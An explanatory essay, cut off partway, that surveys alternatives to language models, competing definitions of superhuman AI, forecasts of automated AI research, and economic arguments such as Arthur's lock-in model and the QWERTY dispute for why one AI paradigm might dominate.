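Program synthesis starts with a description of what a program should do, often a few examples of inputs and outputs. A search procedure combines basic operations into candidate programs, runs them on the examples and keeps any that give the right answers. The result can be a short, exact rule that someone can read and check, and a few examples may be enough to find it.

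The difficulty is the number of candidate programs. With 50 basic operations, there are nearly 100 quadrillion programs ten operations long. If a neural network could narrow each choice to the three most promising operations, there would be only 59,049. Ndea, the laboratory that François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop after leaving Google, is based on this idea of using deep learning to guide a rigorous search, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*.

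Ndea compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012, when deep learning had just begun to win major image-recognition contests. It says that every leading AI laboratory has started to explore program synthesis, but that most see it as a small part of what AGI needs, while Ndea considers it as important as deep learning. The company has 15 people, according to Y Combinator's *Ndea*, and its method is hard to judge from statements of intent.

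The strongest demonstrations of the general idea use language models to write the candidate programs. Chollet's ARC benchmark is a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured example grids. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs per puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved about half of the public test puzzles. Later that year OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a semi-private set of ARC puzzles by reasoning at length, without a hand-built search over programs.

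Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, works in a similar way on harder problems. Gemini proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work.

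*Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models*, a tutorial at the POPL 2026 conference, calls language models a powerful but opaque new engine for program synthesis, which programming-language researchers had approached for decades through formal logic and exhaustive search. So program synthesis is mostly a component used with language models today. Ndea would make it a rival to them if its search could learn new skills from a few examples without a general language model to suggest the programs, but Ndea has not yet shown that it can.

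### Copying a brain

A whole brain emulation would inherit its abilities from the brain it copied, so the approach has no learning signal in the usual sense. Researchers would judge an emulation by how closely its activity and behaviour matched the original. The project's *Research Report* distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to match what the brain does. An emulation must also do so through the same internal dynamics, at a chosen level of biological detail.

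To emulate a brain, researchers slice or expand a preserved one and photograph it in enough detail to see the connections between neurons. Software traces those connections to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome. Researchers also record living neurons, because a connection's position does not show how strongly or how quickly it acts. They then use both kinds of data to set a model's parameters, run the model and compare the results with a real animal. To count as a minimal emulation, a model must cover at least 95% of the neurons in at least 95% of the brain's volume, include different cell types and run on the timescale at which neurons fire.

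The most advanced work is on fruit flies. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a computer model of more than 125,000 neurons from the adult fly's connectome. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons control feeding. However, the model greatly simplifies neurons and reproduces a few circuits rather than a fly's whole behaviour. A scientist at MIT's McGovern Institute concludes that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to simulate a brain.

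The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the latest survey of the field, identifies data as the main bottleneck, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No one has yet recorded the full brain of any organism at the level of single neurons. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* explains that researchers' ability to map connections is improving faster than their ability to record activity. Still, according to the report, it is increasingly plausible that brains with fewer than a million neurons, such as those of flies and bees, could be faithfully emulated within a decade for a few hundred million dollars.

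*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the cost of mapping one neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would still cost about $86 billion, not including recording their activity or building the model. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work on emulation, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* project page. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* forecasts a human emulation in a few decades.

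Emulation could therefore compete with other approaches to AI in principle, but in practice it is a tool for neuroscience. It is unlikely to produce the first superhuman system unless progress in other kinds of AI stops or AI greatly speeds up the neuroscience. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects a different kind of brain-like AGI, which would use the brain's learning methods without copying any particular brain.

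### New architectures for language models

State-space and diffusion language models learn from text, so they belong to the same paradigm as ChatGPT, though they sometimes appear on lists of alternatives to it. A much more efficient design would make language models harder for other kinds of AI to beat.

Where a transformer consults every earlier token, a state-space model such as Mamba keeps a memory of fixed size, *h*, and updates it with each new token, *x*:

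*h*ₜ = *A*ₜ*h*ₜ₋₁ + *B*ₜ*x*ₜ.

The matrices *A* and *B* determine how much old information stays in memory and how much new information enters. In Mamba, they depend on the current token. The memory's fixed size keeps the computation needed for long texts low, but the model must eventually discard something, such as a telephone number from 50 pages earlier.

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe et al., 2024) compared models of 8 billion parameters trained on identical data, using roughly comparable amounts of computation. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tests, but did worse when they had to copy from the text or learn from examples in it. A hybrid in which only 7% of layers used attention beat the transformer on all 12 standard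 tests, by an average of 2.65 percentage points. The researchers predicted that it would also generate text up to eight times faster. Nvidia has since combined Mamba and attention layers in its Nemotron 3 models, so language-model developers are already incorporating Mamba into their models.

Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens in a passage instead of writing it from left to right. To generate text, the network starts with every token hidden and reveals many at each step, which can be very fast. However, *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text* (Nie et al., 2024) found that diffusion models needed about 16 times as much compute as transformers trained in the ordinary way to predict text equally well, although both improved at a similar rate as compute grew.

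Diffusion models compare better when text is scarce. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model repeatedly on a limited amount of text. The ordinary models soon stopped benefiting from the repetition, while the diffusion models kept improving and overtook them. Diffusion training hides different tokens each time, so the network gets a new prediction task from the same passage. If developers run short of good text later this decade, they might accept the extra computation that diffusion requires. All of these experiments used models far smaller than the K2 flagship, so the exact ratios may not hold at the frontier.

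### Comparison with the language-model frontier

Funding affects how quickly an approach can be tested, though it does not prove that the approach is right. ABC News reported in June that investors are committing trillions of dollars to leading language-model developers. AMI Labs and World Labs, which are developing alternatives, have each raised about $1 billion. None of the alternatives has come close to the range of language models, which already do research, engineering and office work. The alternatives have done best on tasks that are hard to learn from text, such as moving a robot's arm, and on tasks where a computer can easily check success, such as games.

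| Approach | Learns from | Strongest result | Backing | Main weakness | Role in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Text and other data, then rewards | Engineering projects lasting days, with hundreds of subagents | Trillions of dollars in commitments | Little direct experience of the physical world | The frontier |
| JEPA | Changes in embeddings of video and other data | 84.9% success in robot control with about 39 million parameters | $1.03 billion for AMI Labs | Brittle outside familiar conditions; no general system | Component; rival by intention |
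| Generative world models | Images and video | Atlas's reconstructions from a few photographs; Genie 4's interactive scenes | $8.2 billion purchase of World Labs; Google | Invented details; no goals of their own | Tool and training ground |
| Experience without human data | Rewards from the agent's own actions | AlphaZero in board games; Dreamer in Minecraft | Sequoia, Sovereign AI and Nvidia support Ineffable | Few realistic places to practise | Rival if it works; a milder form is already part of language models |
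| Program synthesis | Examples or tests that a program must satisfy | AlphaEvolve's matrix method, with Gemini writing the programs | Ndea has 15 people; large laboratories also use it | Too many candidates to search without guidance | Component |
| Whole brain emulation | Measurements of a brain | Predictions about feeding circuits in a fly | Fewer than 500 people | Too few recordings of living neurons | Tool for neuroscience; distant rival |
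| State-space and diffusion language models | Text | A mostly Mamba hybrid that beat a transformer of equal size | Language-model developers | Pure Mamba copies poorly; diffusion needs more compute | Architectures within the language-model paradigm |

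## What "superhuman" means and the order in which capabilities arrive

Some AI systems other than language models, such as AlphaZero and AlphaFold, are already superhuman in a single domain. People who forecast superhuman AI usually mean something much more capable, but their definitions differ.

### Four bars

| Bar | Whom the AI has to beat | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | The best people at one task | Several paradigms have passed it |
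| Most cognitive tasks | A typical person | Disputed for the best language models |
| Virtually all cognitive tasks | The top experts in each field | No public system has passed it |
| Virtually all human activities | Organisations of tens of thousands of experts | No public system has passed it |

Very different AI systems have passed the lowest bar, superhuman performance in one domain. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with rules that its engineers had largely written by hand, with help from grandmasters. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world, in 2016, and by 2020 AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures were often close to laboratory accuracy. None of the three is a language model. If one domain were enough, the first superhuman AI would be a chess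 program from the 1990s, and several paradigms would already have been superhuman at the same time. Which kind of AI will be superhuman first is an open question only under the broader bars.

The second bar is roughly what people mean by AGI, but nobody has agreed on a list of tasks or on how many of them make "most". Early in 2026, the commentator Dean Ball suggested that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was more or less AGI already. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at the AI evaluator METR, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She pointed out that the model could not reliably run a profitable vending machine, and that AI agents still lagged behind people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory. Anthropic has released much stronger models since, so her assessment may be out of date, but a better model would not settle the underlying dispute over what counts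 as "most".

The third bar compares the AI with the best specialist in every field instead of a typical person. Genewein and colleagues think a system that matched experts in every field, without exceeding them, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, but they reserve the word for the fourth bar. To meet that bar, an AI must reliably beat tens of thousands of experts working with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The technology is fixed at 2010 because better tools let people do more, so a comparison with "humans" would otherwise get harder every year. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one and then asking it.

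Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel, so enough expert-level systems working together might pass the fourth bar without any one of them improving. Their definition also doesn't require the systems to be of the same kind. A language model that planned experiments, a protein predictor and a robot controller could pass the bar together even if none of them could pass it alone.

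The group also gives a reason for not fussing over exact thresholds. It takes as its inspiration a formal measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both among its members. In symbols, the score of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum covers every task *μ* that a computer could in principle simulate. *V* is the reward the agent can expect to earn on the task, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple tasks therefore count for more, and one extra bit of complexity halves a task's weight. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. It is still a useful idea, since it makes intelligence a continuous scale on which AGI and superintelligence are regions rather than points.

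However, an agent that was brilliant at nine-tenths of all tasks and hopeless at the rest might have a high average score and still fail a bar set at "virtually all" tasks. The bars in the table depend on the order in which AI overtakes people at individual tasks. The one-domain bar is met when AI overtakes people at the first task, and the bar for all tasks is met when it overtakes them at the last. "Virtually all" only lets a forecaster ignore the last few tasks.

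### Jagged profiles and Moravec's paradox

An AI system has a jagged profile if its ability is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to have one, because it will be superhuman at many things by the time it reaches the human median on its weaker ones. A profile can be jagged even within a single field. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed about half the time at software engineering tasks that would take a person years or decades. The forecast covers only tasks that need few new ideas and have results that are easy and cheap to check.

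The best-known claim about the pattern is Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made those skills so efficient that we barely notice using them. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and badly, so it is easier for a machine to outperform them.

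In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spaced that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published the same month by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. As Moravec would have predicted, AI proved the hypothesis before a language model could reliably control a body.

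Part of the gap between mathematics and robotics reflects how forgiving each task is of failure, and it would remain even if the two were equally difficult in Moravec's sense. A proof only has to work once, because a checker can throw away any number of failed attempts, but a robot has to succeed nearly every time. If a robot with a 61% success rate could make ten independent attempts and keep the best, it would fail about once in 12,000. A robot in a real kitchen can't discard its failures this way, because a plate it drops stays broken.

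A rival explanation for the order is training data. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of mathematics but hardly any data from moving limbs. The robot controller in *JEPA Dots* suggests that even a very small network can become competent at some kinds of movement if it learns from the right data, though its success rates can't be compared directly with those from Artificial Analysis because the tasks were different.

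If movement is hard for AI because evolution has made animals so good at it, it should be hard for every kind of AI, but if it is hard because text contains so little of it, the paradox applies mainly to language models and similar systems. Deep Blue is some evidence against the data explanation, since IBM's engineers achieved superhuman chess without any large body of text, at a time when robots could barely walk. A selection effect may also make the paradox look stronger than it is. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, and omitting them makes human and machine difficulty look like opposites.

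### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked people who had recently published at six leading AI venues when machines would be able to do 39 specific tasks and when two versions of full automation would be feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results. According to *What to do if you take AGI seriously*, 2,778 researchers took part, which made the survey the largest of its kind. Because the questions were about feasibility, respondents were supposed to ignore slow adoption and laws that kept machines out of a job.

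For the first version, in which unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task, the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in the same team's survey a year before. For the second version, in which every human occupation becomes fully automatable, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

These two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task ought to be able to do every job, but the wording moved the answer by 69 years. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, mentions another large framing effect in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Respondents gave different forecasts depending on whether the survey named a year and asked for a probability, or named a probability and asked for a year. The project concludes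 that most of the experts had not thought much about the matter. It also notes that in December 2025, an aggregate of two prediction sites, Metaculus and Manifold, put even odds on AGI by 2030.

The forecasts for individual tasks are more useful here because events have already tested some of them. The survey gave a 50% date for each, and six of them make a fair comparison:

| Task | 50% date | Position in December 2026 |
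|---|---|---|
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | By 2028 | Done |
| Download and fine-tune an open language model unaided | By 2028 | Done |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | By about 2033 | Unclear: robots fold clothes in demonstrations, but the task also requires speed |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | About 2040 | Not done |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2045 | Done |
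| Solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2050 | Done: the Riemann hypothesis |

The researchers were about right on the software tasks but wrong by two decades on mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention, among other results, an OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. If we count laundry as still undone, four of the 15 possible pairs among the six tasks have also come out in the reverse of the predicted order. Each of the four consists of a physical task and a mathematical one. For example, the researchers expected a robot to wire a house before an AI could write publishable mathematics, whereas Moravec's paradox would have predicted the correct order.

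Six tasks are too few to judge how well the researchers predicted the order overall. But they suggest that the same survey's date for "every possible task" is a poor guide to which tasks will come last, even though the date depends on those tasks.

### The AI Futures Project's ladder

The AI Futures Project largely avoids the term AGI and forecasts a series of narrower milestones:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI that can do all of a leading AI company's coding. As a practical test, the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.
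- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** an AI that can fully automate research on AI software. This needs "research taste" as well as coding, meaning the judgement to choose good directions and experiments and to learn from the results.
- **Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR):** an AI that is ahead of a company's best human researcher by twice as much as that researcher is ahead of the median one.
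- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- **Artificial superintelligence (ASI):** an AI ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

If *m* is the ability of the median professional and *b* that of the best human, ASI begins at *b* + 2(*b* − *m*). On a scale where the median scores 100 and the best person 130, that would be 190. This rule quantifies "superhuman", but it requires a scale on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability. Such a scale is fairly easy to build for chess and much harder for law or management. The rule also uses individuals as its standard, so an AI that met it could fall short of the ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe, at least until someone ran very many copies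 of it.

The first three steps concern only AI research, and TED-AI is the first to require broad ability. That makes sense if the aim is to predict when AI will begin to speed up its own development. As a result, the steps are most detailed in the area where language models are strongest. The project calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough".

The original forecasting model used METR's time horizons to estimate when the first step would happen. METR measures a software task's difficulty by how long a human expert would take to do it, and an AI model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The forecasters estimated how fast the horizon was growing and guessed how long it would have to be for an Automated Coder. The forecast date depends heavily on that guess. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel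 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Measurements of these horizons are becoming less precise as models improve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls forecasting in January, when Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours, that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because METR had too few long tasks left to tell strong models apart.

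By August the forecasters preferred a different method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. With Kokotajlo's estimates of an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder, the wait is

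5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028. The overall forecasts combined this method with time horizons and with the growth of AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo's came out somewhat earlier. The weak point is the first input. A METR study had measured uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself thought too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees, asked in April, gave answers that averaged 4.

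The dates moved a long way in less than a year:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026, median for AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026, median for AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026, median for AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026, SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The last row is a bigger change than it looks, because the Superhuman AI Researcher is a step above the Automated Coder. In August, Lifland gave the lower step a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070. In November, he thought the higher step would probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. All the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

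A METR investigation inside Anthropic changed their minds. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it historically had, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed its own policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI.

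Several simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the forecasters ran their full model and kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a match to a smaller speed-up in May. Many of the methods start from the same report about the same company, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods would be.

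### Where the ladder might break

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He expects the later steps to follow quickly, since such a researcher could build better AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that automating AI research would lead so quickly to the later steps. METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but its report contains no evidence on whether an automated AI researcher would soon become as good as the top experts in everything else. The obstacle might be the need for data from outside AI research, such as records of how people do work whose quality is hard to judge.

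Tadepalli also doubts the size of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made their work up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a factor of seven would mean the company should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade-off, and the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to use frontier AI instead of an older model. On the same assumptions, that implies a factor of about 1.3. The speed-ups at the two companies may differ, but people's impressions of their own productivity are an unreliable basis for predicting dates.

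In a small model on the forum LessWrong, a jagged profile among researchers' own skills is enough to delay TED-AI by 20 months. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides research taste into two skills. One is predicting whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which a later experiment can confirm. The other is knowing whether the thing being measured is worth improving, which is harder to check. In the AI Futures Project's model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. If both skills improve that fast, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation a year, TED-AI arrives in February 2029. The slower rate is an assumption.

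This seems to me the most important disagreement about the ladder. The evidence for rapid progress on the lower steps is strong and comes from several sources.

 For the step from AI research to everything else, forecasters have little to extrapolate, because no trend yet connects the two.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra has proposed milestones that apply to any sector of the economy and don't start from coding. They are based on how much a sector would produce if all the humans disappeared from it. Suppose humans and machines together produce 100 units, machines alone would produce *A*, and humans alone would produce *H*. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, calls the first milestone adequacy, which machines reach when *A* rises above zero. In the full scheme on Planned Obsolescence, parity comes when *A* exceeds *H*, so that losing the machines would reduce output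 more than losing the people. Supremacy comes when *A* exceeds 100, meaning that the machines would produce more without humans than with them.

Farming shows why the three differ. Without machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but without farmers to run the machines, output would be zero. Farm machines are therefore immensely valuable but have not even reached adequacy. Chess is at the other extreme, because a human partner can now only slow a chess program down.

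Under this scheme, the AI Futures Project's coding milestone requires parity, since a company reaches it when it would rather lose its engineers than its coding AI. The November test for a Superhuman AI Researcher is also a kind of parity, though against a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. An AI could pass both tests and still be worse than people at some parts of the job. In December 2025 the project had described the researcher milestone as making all human researchers obsolete, which sounds much more like supremacy. Forecasters who define "full automation" differently could give different dates for it even if they agreed about everything that will happen in 2027.

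Cotra applies her three thresholds to AI research and to AI production, which includes mines, chip factories and power plants. In April 2026 she expected adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Production would follow as AI spread through the physical economy and learned to operate robots. Her sequence puts thinking before physical work, consistent with Moravec's paradox, while the AI Futures Project's ladder covers only cognitive tasks.

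The physical part is also where people disagree most. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra argues that AI able to sustain and reproduce itself without people is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never exist. They disagree about the skills of humanoid robots and about tacit knowledge, which a language model can't learn from text because experienced workers have it but nobody has written it down.

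### Whether another paradigm would follow the same order

The AI Futures Project defines the milestones on its ladder without mentioning language models. Any machine that could replace a company's engineers would be an Automated Coder, whatever it had learned from. But the forecasters base their dates on the time horizons of models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, and on how much these models help programmers, so a robot controller could improve a hundredfold without affecting either measure.

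Coding comes early for language models, largely because of how they learn. Programs are plentiful as text, which suits pretraining, and easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. The people who build the models are also programmers, so they notice weaknesses in coding quickly and have a strong incentive to fix them. These reasons don't apply to a system that learns from video.

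A JEPA trained on robots would probably learn to handle objects long before it could write a payment system, if it ever could. David Silver's proposed superlearner would begin with basic movement and progress to science, nearly the reverse of the order in which language models have advanced. An emulation of a human brain might gain all its abilities at once, and it could reach the second bar without first becoming superhuman at anything except perhaps speed. AlphaZero reached none of the milestones, despite being superhuman at three board games.

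How much these orders would differ depends on why Moravec's paradox holds. If perception and movement are hard for any learner, a system that started with them might spend years on the first steps and then learn mathematics relatively easily. If language models struggle with movement mainly because their training data contains so little of it, a system with better data could soon overcome the difficulty. The small robot controllers described earlier are weak evidence for the second explanation, but none has shown as broad a range of skills as a one-year-old.

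Different AI paradigms could also be the first to reach different milestones. In the *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo finds it especially plausible that current AI is limited in its ability to keep learning after training and to learn from little data. He doubts that AI needs to overcome either limitation before it can automate most AI research, and he expects paradigm shifts to follow soon after that research speeds up. Cotra similarly expects automated research to produce systems that learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's models need. On this view, a language model could be the first Automated Coder and the first Superhuman AI Researcher, while the first system to surpass experts at virtually everything might be a different kind of AI that language models helped invent.

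## Why one paradigm might dominate

Anyone developing a successor to language models has to compete for money, chips and researchers with a technology that already works and has customers. There are several arguments that this competition will leave one kind of AI far ahead of the rest. Most of these arguments are older than ChatGPT, so there is now some evidence on whether they hold.

### Copying instead of inventing

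Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the advanced AI systems in use at any one time would probably be very similar, which he called homogeneity. His first reason was that training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a developer that has enough computation to train one can run a great many copies.

The K2 flagship, trained on 17 trillion tokens, illustrates the gap. As a rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. The computation used to train the model could therefore generate about 51 trillion tokens, enough to run some 32,000 copies for a year at 50 tokens a second each. Chips generate text less efficiently than they train, so the real number would be lower but still large. Hubinger concluded that developers would adapt an existing model to each new job instead of training another from scratch.

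Adapting an existing model works only if the model has already learned something relevant to the job. Nobody could have made AlphaFold by giving a chatbot a little extra training, because AlphaFold needed measured protein structures and a network designed to use them. The argument is much stronger for office work, where most jobs draw on the same written knowledge.

Hubinger also expected most organisations to license the first advanced system, since building a competitor would cost much more. Those that did compete, such as a state unwilling to depend on another state's AI, would copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run is very expensive. The second prediction has held up more clearly than the first. Most businesses buy access to someone else's model, but at least ten developers have trained successful model families of their own. Nearly all of them have used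 the same method, and some have also copied one another's designs.

One reader of Hubinger's argument offered the Manhattan Project as a counterexample. The project developed two different atomic bombs at once, a gun-type weapon and an implosion weapon, because its leaders were unsure which would work. But they had no successful bomb to copy. Hubinger's argument is weakest when nobody knows what works. AI developers were in a similar position before GPT-3 and would be again if language models stopped improving.

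Hubinger also argues that developers would use the first advanced AI to help build the next, passing on its characteristics, and that by the time smaller and more reckless groups could afford to build something comparable, the leaders would have moved on. He was thinking mainly of alignment, meaning whether a system's goals match what people want from it. The argument that each AI would help build the next is less convincing for paradigms. Language models already write training text for other language models, which favours the existing method, but an AI that could do research might also discover a better one.

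Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed that Hubinger's first three reasons pointed to similar algorithms. He objected that systems with the same algorithm could still differ in the data developers used to adapt them to particular jobs, and that this data would strongly affect their alignment. He advised people always to specify the respect in which they thought AI systems would be homogeneous. (Shah expected most systems to be aligned anyway, because people would work to make them so.)

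Hubinger replied that such training matters only up to a point. He argued that a sufficiently general system can already do the task, so a developer only has to direct it to do so, which probably leaves its underlying goals unchanged. When Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3, Hubinger suggested that it would become true once models pursued their own objectives fairly coherently, though he was quite uncertain. The K2 team later succeeded in merging five specialised copies of its flagship model, which fits part of his reply because it showed that the specialised skills were compatible. However, it isn't evidence about the models' goals, which Shah and Hubinger were disputing. They largely agreed about how AI would be built.

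### Arthur's model of early luck

Hubinger explains why developers would copy a method that had already won. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur studied how one technology can win when two start out evenly matched. He considered technologies with increasing returns, where each new adopter makes the technology more attractive to the next. For example, engineers might learn from its failures, or suppliers might start making parts for it.

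An earlier version of the model, which Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, works through in detail, has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common types of customer. Suppose that offices naturally prefer A and factories prefer B. Customers arrive one at a time in random order, and each makes a permanent choice of whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. If *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ are the numbers of customers who have already chosen each, the values might be:

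| Customer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 15 + 2*n*ᴬ | 10 + 2*n*ᴮ |
| Factory | 10 + 2*n*ᴬ | 15 + 2*n*ᴮ |

At first, customers follow their natural preference, which is worth five points. Each customer in A's lead adds two points to A's appeal, so once A is three customers ahead, its lead is worth six points and every new customer chooses A, even those who prefer B. Each choice extends the lead, so the market is locked in. The same happens in B's favour if B gets three customers ahead first.

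In a market of three offices and three factories, all six customers choose technology A if the offices happen to arrive first, and B if the factories do. If the two types alternate, each technology gets three customers. The customers and their preferences are the same in all three cases. With random arrivals, lock-in takes nine customers on average, and about 94% of markets have locked in by the 21st customer.

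Before lock-in, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, like a gambler's winnings from tossing a coin. If A needs a lead of *u* to win and B needs a lead of *v*, the probability that A wins is

*v* / (*u* + *v*).

In the example, *u* and *v* are both three, so each technology has an even chance of winning. If offices preferred A by 11 points instead of five, B would need a lead of six to win them over. A's chance of winning would then rise to two-thirds, but B could still win by luck.

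The winner can also be the worse technology. Suppose all customers are alike, and that A is worth 10 + *n*ᴬ and B is worth 7 + 3*n*ᴮ, where *n* is the number of customers who have already chosen each technology. The first customer chooses A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and so nobody chooses B. After 100 customers, A is worth 110 to the next one. If the first 100 had chosen B, B would have been worth 307. But B is still worth only 7, so a government would have to subsidize the next customer by more than 103 points to change the choice.

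AI developers resemble Arthur's customers much more than AI users do. Users can switch from one chatbot to another in minutes, since both understand ordinary language. But each team that trains a language model may leave behind published methods, reusable software and experienced engineers, which make a language model a better choice for the next team.

Arthur's simple model assumes that customers can't wait and that nobody owns either technology or sells it at a loss to build up a following. In AI, investors can wait, and they can own a technology and sell it at a loss. AMD's purchase of World Labs, for example, could support generative world models for years before they have many customers. But Arthur also found that expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. If everyone believes that language models will win, researchers may avoid the alternatives for that reason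 alone.

Lock-in also requires returns to keep rising. If the benefit of a lead in the first example stopped growing at four points, it could never outweigh a five-point preference, and offices and factories would keep choosing different technologies. Arthur gives a historical example in which differences between users kept two technologies in use. Cotton manufacturers used two kinds of spinning machine until the 1920s, partly because one was more efficient and the other could handle a wider range of cotton.

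### The QWERTY dispute

Arthur's model shows that lock-in is possible but not how often it happens. The most famous historical example is the QWERTY keyboard, whose designer arranged the letters in the 1870s to stop the typing bars from jamming. Typists learned it, employers bought it and teachers taught it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) made it the standard illustration of a market trapped with an inferior technology, and argued that the keyboard August Dvorak patented in 1936 was better. David's main evidence, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), was that US Navy experiments had found that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

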